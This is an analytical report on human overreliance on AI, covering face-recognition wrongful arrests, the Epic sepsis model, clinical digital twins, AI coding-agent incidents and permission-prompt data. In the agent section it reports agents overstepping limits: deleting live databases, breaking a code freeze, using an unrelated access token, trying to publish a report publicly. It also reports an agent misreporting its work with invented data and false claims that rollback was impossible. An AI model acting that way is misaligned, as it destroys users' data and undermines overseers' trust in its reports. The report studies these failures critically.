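In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The following March, the city's police sent three stills from the security video to the state police. The man's cap hid part of his face, and King estimates that his eyes were only 17 to 20 pixels apart in the probe image. Software vendors had told him that false matches become much more likely below 35. The state examiner rated the image "poor" but searched for it anyway, in three ways:

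| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| State database, Rank One engine | 243 candidates, with an expired licence photo of Robert Williams in ninth place |
| State database, NEC engine | 243 candidates, none of them Williams |
| FBI database | No candidates |

The state database also held Williams's current licence photo, which neither engine listed. King argues that this omission and the empty FBI result should have made the police suspicious.

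The examiner picked Williams from the 486 candidates by eye, without using the similarity scores. She then compared 13 features of the two faces, eight of which were at least partly hidden in the probe image. Her supervisor received only the two photos and approved the match four minutes later. The Detroit police received one name, with no indication of how many other faces the software had returned.

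The report they received carried a notice in capitals that it was "not a positive identification" and that it did not give them probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped file for Williams, adds that the report left out the similarity score and the other candidates. The complaint is one side's account, and King was also working for that side, but both draw on police documents, and King also uses sworn testimony.

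Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face, but Shinola did not want its employees to appear in court. In July, Bussa instead arranged for Katherine Johnston, a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video, to look at six photos, including Williams's current licence photo. She chose Williams. According to the complaint, she compared the photos with a still she had brought, and another detective had told her that face recognition had already produced a match.

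Bussa wrote in his warrant request, "Facial recognition came back with a hit". According to the complaint, he did not mention that Johnston was not an eyewitness. A magistrate authorised the warrant in August, and on 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters.

The next day, two detectives showed him the still. He held it up beside his face, and they realised he was someone else. They said they had no authority to release him, and he spent about eight more hours in custody, about 30 in total. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

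The word "hit" is good evidence that Bussa treated a lead as an identification. But too much trust in the software may not be the whole explanation. In *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant*, another report for Williams's side, Tarrant (2023) says that the department had not trained new detectives in probable cause or line-ups, and that theft investigators working for the store had pressed for an arrest. Bussa testified in 2022 that he still thought he had acted appropriately, and if he meant it, he had not simply overlooked the notice.

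### Why the line-up did not test the match

A line-up can test a suspicion only if the witness is unlikely to choose an innocent suspect. Face recognition makes that mistake more likely because it selects people who look like the culprit. The people in the other photos usually look less like him, so the witness is likely to choose the same person as the software, because of the same resemblance.

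An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time if the police found him through, say, a mistaken number plate. If the suspect had a 50% chance of being guilty beforehand, a positive identification raises that to 89%. If the police instead found him through face recognition, and the witness picks an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, the identification raises the chance of guilt to only 57%.

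Johnston's choice was even weaker evidence. She had no memory of the thief and could compare the photos only with the footage from which the police had taken the probe image, so she was repeating the state examiner's comparison with less training.

Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, an officer's comparison of the two photos was the only confirmation. Evidence that does not depend on appearance is a better test. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. In the Shinola case, nobody had checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. He says he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

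### The 2024 settlement

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports. The city did not admit liability, but it accepted detailed rules, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Several of them address a specific step in the Williams investigation:

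| What happened to Williams | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| One examiner chose him and a supervisor approved the choice | Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a lead |
| The match led straight to a line-up | Police need separate, reliable evidence against a suspect before a photo line-up |
| The witness had seen only the video | A witness must have seen the culprit in person |
| The witness knew about the match | Police must not tell witnesses that they used face recognition |
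| The detective on the case was in the room | An officer who does not know which photo shows the suspect must run the line-up |
| The warrant rested on the match and the line-up | Police need additional independent evidence for an arrest |

The lead report must also say how many other photos of the person are in the database and when each was taken. If Bussa had received that information, he could have asked why the software had missed the newer licence photo.

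The notice on the report is better too. It still states what detectives cannot legally do with a match, but it now also warns that any result "will always be false when the suspect does not have a photo" in the database, which gives them a reason to doubt the match.

Rules alone had not prevented wrongful arrests before. According to the complaint, the department stopped using face recognition for non-violent thefts in September 2019, but officers arrested Williams four months later based on an older search. In February 2023, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. The settlement is harder to ignore because the court can enforce it until June 2028. The department also had to review every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and notify prosecutors if it found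 no independent evidence.

### Fifteen known wrongful arrests

ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that 15 people in the United States were known to have suffered such an arrest as of June 2026. One of the most recent is Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. In July 2025, US marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. Yu and Wessler say that the police appear not to have checked whether she could have been in Fargo at the time of the crime. She is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

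The true number is probably higher, because a suspect may never learn that software suggested his name. Williams found out because detectives showed him the report. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail in 2021 after Maryland police relied on a false match to seek her arrest, but her case took about five years to become widely known. Police also dispute some cases. A New York police spokesman denied that the force had made false arrests based on matches, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. The force had arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

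The count of 15, like the list of fabricated citations, can't give an error rate without a total, which here is the number of arrests that followed a search. Detroit's review could supply that total for one city. Most of the victims in the known cases were Black, and federal tests found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than 100. But the count would also depend on how often police search for Black suspects and whose photos are in the databases.

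Courts have begun to treat the failure to look for other evidence as a violation of the suspect's rights. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio's complaint cites a policy the detective's department already had, that a face recognition match was only a lead.

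### The Epic sepsis model

In hospitals, managers first decide whether to believe a vendor's claims about a model, and clinicians then decide whether to believe each alert. The best-known audit of such a model mainly tested the managers' decision.

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked its scores against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between them. With the alert set at a score of 6, within the range that Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

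| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. It also added little to what the staff already knew, since clinicians had given antibiotics in time in all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught.

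Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 on the usual measure of performance, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so a coin toss would get 0.5.

Epic replied that the researchers had not done the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. The objection is fair, but it also means that a hospital could not rely on the published figures without checking them on its own patients. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company now advised hospitals to train it on their own data, had changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and had made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that uses those orders may only reflect the doctor's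 own suspicion.

Later evaluations confirmed that timing was a weakness of the original version. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found a value of 0.62 for scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria. When they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as chance. Lyons and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy varied considerably among nine hospitals in one network.

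But an inaccurate model can still be useful if staff respond to it well. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients (Tarabichi et al., 2022), Epic's score triggered alerts to doctors and pharmacists for one group. That group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The alert may have helped partly because it brought a pharmacist into the case, an effect that researchers could not detect by auditing the scores.

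The Michigan audit also cannot show that clinicians trusted the alerts too much. Seven out of eight alerts were false, so staff may have ignored them. Overtrust would be more dangerous if clinicians took the absence of an alert to mean the patient was safe, since two-thirds of the sepsis cases never triggered one. Finding out how clinicians respond requires watching them or running experiments, as researchers have done with radiologists.

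### Clinicians who believed predictions the developers knew to be wrong

*Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians used a "digital twin" for head and neck cancer, a model that predicts how a patient would respond to different treatments. Marai's group at the University of Illinois Chicago helped build the model, and in 2025 the group noticed clinicians "trusting unconditionally" its predictions, including some that the developers knew were incorrect.

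This evidence is unusually direct because the developers both saw the trust and knew about the errors. But they do not say how many clinicians or predictions were involved, or whether any patient received the wrong treatment. They tell the story to argue for a research programme, so it shows that such trust occurs but not how often.

The clinicians on Marai's team reasonably explained that people trusted the group's models because researchers had validated some of them on large datasets from several international centres. The buyers of Epic's model needed that kind of validation. But it gives only an average, which is a poor guide to a patient who differs from those in the data.

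The interface included a gallery of the most similar earlier patients to show doctors where a prediction came from. The people who had helped build the tool liked the gallery, but other users did not open it or see its purpose. Marai and colleagues conclude that explanations help little if users have to look for them, because people who already trust a prediction have no reason to look. Customers who trusted Air Canada's chatbot likewise had no reason to open the link in its answer.

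Marai and colleagues favour warnings that appear without a click. One design for the digital twin puts a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon beside each recommendation to show how much patient data supports it. It also displays a second prediction, based on the most similar patients, to make the doctor pause when the two disagree. The designers had considered bolder markers, which covered the prediction, and plain text warnings, which Marai and colleagues compare to the ineffective disclaimers on AI search summaries. They do not report whether the icon or the second prediction made anyone more careful.

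### Design causes the police and hospital systems share

All three systems made it too easy to get an answer. Michigan's search engines returned a full list of candidates whether or not the thief was in the database, so the examiner could always find someone who looked roughly right. The FBI's system returned nothing for the same picture, so an empty result was technically possible. A minimum score or a check on image quality would have made an empty result more likely. Such limits would also lose some correct leads, so police have a reason to resist them. The thumbs-down icon is a milder remedy because the doctor still gets a prediction but can see that little data supports it.

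The scores also came without relevant error rates. Bussa could not have looked up how often a ninth-place candidate from a poor image turns out to be the culprit, because nobody had measured it. But after an audit like Michigan's, a hospital could tell its staff that about one in eight patients with an alert has sepsis, which is far more useful than a score of 6. It would have to repeat the audit as its patients and treatments changed.

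Finally, the apparent second opinions were not independent. Johnston looked at the same footage as the software, and Epic's model drew on doctors' own suspicions. The digital twin's second prediction may also share the main model's errors if both use the same patient records. Displaying two such sources side by side may increase users' confidence without improving their accuracy.

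## Incident reports: AI agents given permission to act

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages. It can delete a file before anyone has read what it was about to do, so the user may learn of the error only from the damage. By contrast, a detective who receives a false match from an AI system still has to request a warrant, and a doctor who sees a wrong score still has to order the treatment, which gives each of them a chance to catch the error.

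Trusting an agent means deciding in advance which files, accounts and commands it may use, whereas a chatbot's user reads each answer before deciding whether to believe it. Many products add permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Approving an action that the agent should not take is a form of overreliance.

Public bodies don't investigate most of these failures. The fullest accounts come from users who described their losses online and from the companies that responded.

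### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses. In July 2025 he tried Replit, a service where people describe the software they want and an agent builds it. This is called vibe coding, and Replit advertised itself as "the safest place" for it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts what happened through his posts.

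He built a prototype within hours and by 17 July was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. A day later he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs with invented data and false reports. He then found that it had deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing without his permission. Software companies often enforce a freeze with a system that rejects changes, but Lemkin's was only an instruction in a chat, which could influence what the model generated next but not block a command. On 20 July he tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps.

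According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but repeating the order did not block the agent from acting. The same account admits to a second wrong assumption: "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database." Lemkin thought his experiments were safely separate from his live data, which may be why he kept using an agent he had already caught inventing reports.

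The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. He believed this at first, but the rollback worked when he tried it. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Lemkin's trust in the agent nearly made him give up on data he could recover, whereas misplaced trust usually makes people too optimistic. He later told Fortune, for *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

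Masad confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit also made two main changes to the product.

First, Replit separated the development database, where the agent works, from the live one. Replit's *Development and production* states that the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. But if the agent deletes a table in the development database, Replit applies that change to the live database when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection then depends on the user reading the prompt.

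The second change was a planning-only mode, which Replit (2025) introduced that September. Replit's *Plan Mode* described it as a way to work with the agent "without changing your app's code or data". The company's newer guide, *Plan vs build mode*, tells users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and to say explicitly if they do not want the agent to carry it out. Unless Replit's software also blocks changes, those users again rely on a written instruction, as Lemkin did, although the agent can no longer write to their live data.

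### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms. The agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume contained the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

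The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane had chosen an expensive model and given it written safety rules. But the agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data.

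Railway replied a few days later through Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the deletion but differ on other points:

| | Crane, the day after | Railway's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Every token gives full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Stored in the same volume and deleted with it | Railway also kept backups elsewhere, and the deletion made the user's backups look unavailable |
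| Undo | None | None for commands sent by software, but 48 hours for deletions on Railway's website |
| Data | Three months missing | All recovered |

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by software and promised to make the choice of token clearer. The Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports that the company got its data back.

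Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* questions Crane's decision to store the token where he did. His case is a less clear example of trusting an agent too much than Lemkin's, because he had given the agent a routine job in a test environment and never meant it to have access to live data. His most damaging assumptions were about the token and the backups, and Railway's design had encouraged both.

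### A professor's lecture notes, November 2026

Anthropic's Claude deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story as a public warning. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not delete them.

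Baude had asked only for new page numbers. The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access during a job, though people tend to judge the risk by how hard the job sounds. An agent that can edit a folder to renumber pages can often delete everything in it.

Instructions to stay within a safe area can also fail. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation from September 2026 against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cross reports that the user had told the agent to change only a test copy, but that the agent misread the boundary between folders because of a Windows feature that links them.

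### How far to believe these accounts

Lemkin and Crane wrote while they were angry and before they knew the outcome. Crane had contacted lawyers and was under pressure from his own customers, which gave him reasons to stress the vendors' failings. But both men published details that the companies could check, and both companies confirmed that an agent had deleted live data. Crane's claim that three months of records were gone turned out to be wrong within the week.

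The companies have better records, but they also have reasons to be selective about what they report. Railway used the same post to promote its tools for agents, and Replit had a reputation for safety to protect.

The agents' own explanations deserve the least weight. When Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied with a list of the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. Lemkin's agent gave panic as its reason. A model generates these explanations afterward, in response to an accusing question, and it can make up a motive just as it can make up a court case. Crane's exchange is evidence that the agent had his rules available, but it does not establish why the agent broke them.

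Errors can also spread into the databases researchers use to count incidents. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

These cases, like the counts of fabricated citations and wrongful arrests, cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Companies see more of what their agents do than outsiders do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agents' mistakes. In one case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic published these examples without saying how many tasks went well.

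### Access, undo and status reports

All three agents had access to more than their tasks required. Limiting access is the most reliable design remedy because it works even if the model ignores instructions and the user misses an error. If Railway's set-up process had steered Crane to a token that worked only for web addresses, Railway would have refused the command to delete the volume. After his own incident, Lemkin advised users to be completely sure what data an agent can touch, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

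Restricting an agent's access has drawbacks. An agent that can't see the live database can't diagnose a fault there, and a user who has to grant each permission separately may give up and grant everything. Replit's read-only copy is a sensible compromise because it lets the agent investigate without being able to delete data.

An undo function limits the damage from a mistake if the agent cannot remove it along with the data. Dropbox met that condition for Baude. At Railway, Crane's backups appeared to have been deleted with the database, and Crane did not know for at least 30 hours whether the database was recoverable.

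Undo works better for deletions than for messages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. If the report had been published, someone could have deleted it from the site, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. Even a product with excellent backups therefore needs to check what an agent sends before it goes out.

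Status reports are a separate weakness because users rely on the agent's account of its own work, as Schwartz and Brooks did when they asked ChatGPT for reassurance. Lemkin's agent had produced false reports about its work before it gave him the false answer about recovery. A better design would take the list of available backups directly from the storage system and display it beside the agent's message. This design can still mislead users if the list is wrong, as Railway's was.

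### How often users approve

Permission prompts are meant to restore the user's chance to review an action before an agent takes it. In coding tools, a prompt typically shows the command and asks the user to allow or refuse it. A command that deletes files may appear in much the same box as one that lists them, with the same choices. After approving dozens of harmless commands, a user may approve the next one without reading it, just as Tesla drivers touched the wheel to silence a warning.

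Most of the public data on this habit comes from Anthropic. Its auto mode post gives approval figures and the settings people chose, mostly from mid-2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study of how behaviour changed with experience among people who had signed up since September 2025.

| Claude Code users | Share |
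|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved | 97% |
| Proposed plans rejected | 39% |
| Sessions that start with permission prompts switched off | 25% |
| Users who have ever switched prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Sessions with every action approved automatically, new users | About 20% |
| The same, after about 750 sessions | More than 40% |

The important measure of carelessness is how often users approve commands they should refuse. These users' overall approval rate of 97% does not prove they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% if 98 of every 100 commands were harmless.

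Anthropic tried to measure how often users refuse dangerous commands by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

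The testers had less to lose than Crane because the projects were not their own. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which might have made them more careful. The decline within sessions fits with repetition dulling attention. But people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so some of the decline may be due to these testers making up a larger share of the later responses.

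The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users do not approve everything by reflex. Plans may be easier to judge than commands because they describe the work in ordinary language and come up less often. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas the main reason to refuse a command is that it looks harmful. Differences in attention therefore explain only part of the gap between the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for commands.

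Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing prompts with auto mode, in which software reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual group may have included more of the work in which a mistake does serious damage.

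Cursor's Gomes and McPeak similarly write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. They were also introducing an automated alternative, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Tests of friction could show whether a better-designed pause can keep users attentive.

### Growing carelessness or earned trust?

People use automatic approval more often as they gain experience, which looks like the complacency that drivers develop over many uneventful trips. Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which gives the habit plenty of time to form.

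The same figures are also consistent with sensible delegation. As people switched to automatic approval, they interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking every command in advance and started watching for signs of trouble. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the gradual change as "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have changed the setting to suit themselves. People who had a bad experience may also have left before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

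More interruptions are reassuring only if a person can step in fast enough. Someone watching an agent write code can stop it and reverse the last change, but the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds, so nobody was likely to interrupt it.

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, one of them destructive, and a user needs ten seconds to read each approval prompt properly. Reading them all takes about 28 hours. If the user can undo the damage in an hour, skipping the prompts is the better choice. If the command would permanently erase three months of customer records, reading the prompts is worth the 28 hours. A user who knows the agent's error rate could reasonably make either choice, depending on how much the agent can reach and whether the damage is reversible. Lemkin and Crane were wrong about those facts, so a policy that would have been reasonable on a test system exposed their live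 data.

On this evidence, prompts are a poor safeguard whichever reading is right, but it is unclear whether experienced users trust agents more than they should. Approval rates broken down by how dangerous each command is would help most to settle this. If experienced users refused 60% of destructive commands and 1% of harmless ones in their own projects, they would be choosing carefully, but if they refused 3% of both, they would be clicking by habit. It would also help to know whether the same people keep prompts on when an agent can reach live data but turn them off for disposable experiments.

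The outcome data would also need to measure serious unrequested harm per million actions, rather than per flagged session, and record whether the user could reverse it. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans but at first left it optional for large organisations. Anthropic could compare how the rate of harm changed in the two groups before and after that date, which would partly account for the differences between them. It could publish the rates without revealing anyone's code.

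## Counts, click data and surveys: how common misplaced trust is

Documented cases prove that people sometimes trust AI systems too much, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times people used the systems. Nobody has that number for the court decisions or the wrongful arrests, and NHTSA's crash reports similarly lack the miles driven with the automation on. Researchers have therefore turned to less direct evidence, such as incident databases, browsing records, tests of AI models and expert opinion.

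### Overreliance in the AI Incident Database

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for overreliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They had three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) check the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 for overreliance. All three flagged the same 147 incidents, or 11%. The yearly number rose as AI spread, and overreliance made up a sustained share of incidents over the decade.

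*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents of all kinds in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It interprets the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make sure it is safe. The rise does not show that people have become less careful, because they may also have used AI more. If they used it three times as much in 2025 as in 2023, the number of incidents per use fell by about a fifth.

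More reporting can also raise the count even if users behave as before, as may have happened with invented citations. *The Watchtower Imperative* considers the totals severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep failures quiet and the law requires reports only above high thresholds.

The share of incidents that involve overreliance is less sensitive to growth in use, because growth should produce more incidents of other kinds too. But the share also depends on what else enters the database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. Ibrahim and colleagues told the models not to count scams as overreliance if the victim did not know that AI had made the content. Suppose overreliance accounts for 11 of 100 incidents in one year and 44 of 400 a few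 years later, when 200 of the 400 are deepfake scams. Its share of all incidents is still 11%, even though its share of incidents other than deepfake scams has doubled to 22%.

The total also depends on the definition. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed the models to count cases where people followed AI output without questioning it, stopped paying attention, or let AI decide alone when the decision needed human judgement. An office that lets software reject applications to save money could meet that definition even if nobody there thought the software was good. AI errors did not count unless a person had also failed to check or supervise. The false Google overview in Munich would probably not qualify, since the court identified no reader who believed it. The models also had only a short description of each case, so they could not identify an inattentive driver if the description did not mention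 where he was looking.

To test the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.53, which Ibrahim and colleagues call moderate. The researcher and the models each labelled 37 incidents as overreliance, but only 26 incidents got that label from both.

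The models may well have missed more cases than they found. The researcher judged 11 (17%) of the 63 rejected incidents in this sample to be overreliance. If that rate held for all 1,192 incidents the models rejected, they missed about 208. Adding those to the 147 they flagged, minus the false positives, would give a total of about 310, or 23% of the database. This estimate is rough because it relies on one person's labels. The appendix also describes the sample as 50 flagged and 50 rejected incidents, which does not match the 37 and 63 in its results. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe trends, but not to support stronger claims about rates.

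### How often people click on the sources

The Munich court held that users of Google's AI Overviews generally have no reason to check them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) shows that they rarely do. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent, in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary.

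| What users did on the results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked on a source in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Part of the difference may come from the searches themselves, because the two columns cover different kinds of search. Google produced a summary for 8% of searches of one or two words, but for 53% of those with ten words or more and 60% of those that began with a question word. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website and has to click, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg wants a number and might have left without clicking even before AI summaries existed. Google could measure the effect of the summaries by hiding them from a random half of users who type the same search.

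Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary. Google may have shown a different page in March, so some visits are probably misclassified. Random errors of this kind would make the difference look smaller than it was.

The 1% figure is good evidence that people seldom open the sources, but it does not show how often a summary misled them. If, hypothetically, 5% of summaries were wrong and users were equally unlikely to click on right and wrong ones, about 990 people in 1,000 visits would not open a source. About 940 of them would have seen a correct summary, which a click would only have confirmed, and about 50 would have seen a wrong one. Some of those 50 would not believe it, and others would check it with another search, which Pew counted separately.

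A reader may open a source to learn more about a summary they have already accepted, so a click does not prove that they checked the summary.

### Asking people whether they check

Asking people whether they check AI output is simpler than observing them, but their answers can be misleading. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* warns that users may not be aware of their own automation bias, and treats observed behaviour as more reliable. The Ford driver in San Antonio, for instance, may have believed he was paying attention to the road, although the car's data showed otherwise.

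Survey wording can also make checking look more common than it is. A person who checks one answer in five can honestly say that they check AI output. If 70% of users say they do and each of them checks a fifth of the answers, users check only 14% of answers overall. Many professionals know what they are supposed to say, and after three years of news about invented citations, few lawyers would admit to filing a citation without looking it up.

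Surveys are more useful for learning about attitudes, which may change before behaviour does. The insurance institute's survey of car owners measured attitudes. To learn about checking itself, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording whether users open sources and ask follow-up questions, along with their stated confidence.

### How often current models guess

How much checking a user should do depends on how often the model is wrong. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, arguing that most benchmarks reward a model for guessing instead of admitting that it does not know. The test deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusing to answer.

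Current models differ widely in how often they guess. At certain settings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of the questions they could not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong, but it excludes correct answers, so a model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate and still be wrong fairly rarely.

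Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, had the highest accuracy on the test, answering 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it did not get right, was therefore about 57% (12 out of 21).

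OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* provides figures for two older models on SimpleQA, a different test of factual knowledge. The last two columns apply the same calculations to all three models:

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 54% |
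| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

The questions differ, so the table cannot be used to rank Claude Fable 5.2 against the others, but it shows how much the measures can diverge. Claude Fable 5.2 has a much higher hallucination rate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, yet the answers it gives are much less likely to be false. A less accurate model with the same hallucination rate would give more wrong answers. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If it had Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate, it would get at least 12% of all the questions wrong.

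A low hallucination rate does not guarantee that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model could score well by declining almost every question. But the rate does matter for trust, because a refusal shows the user that the model has reached the limit of its knowledge. If the model usually guesses instead, the user has to find the errors some other way.

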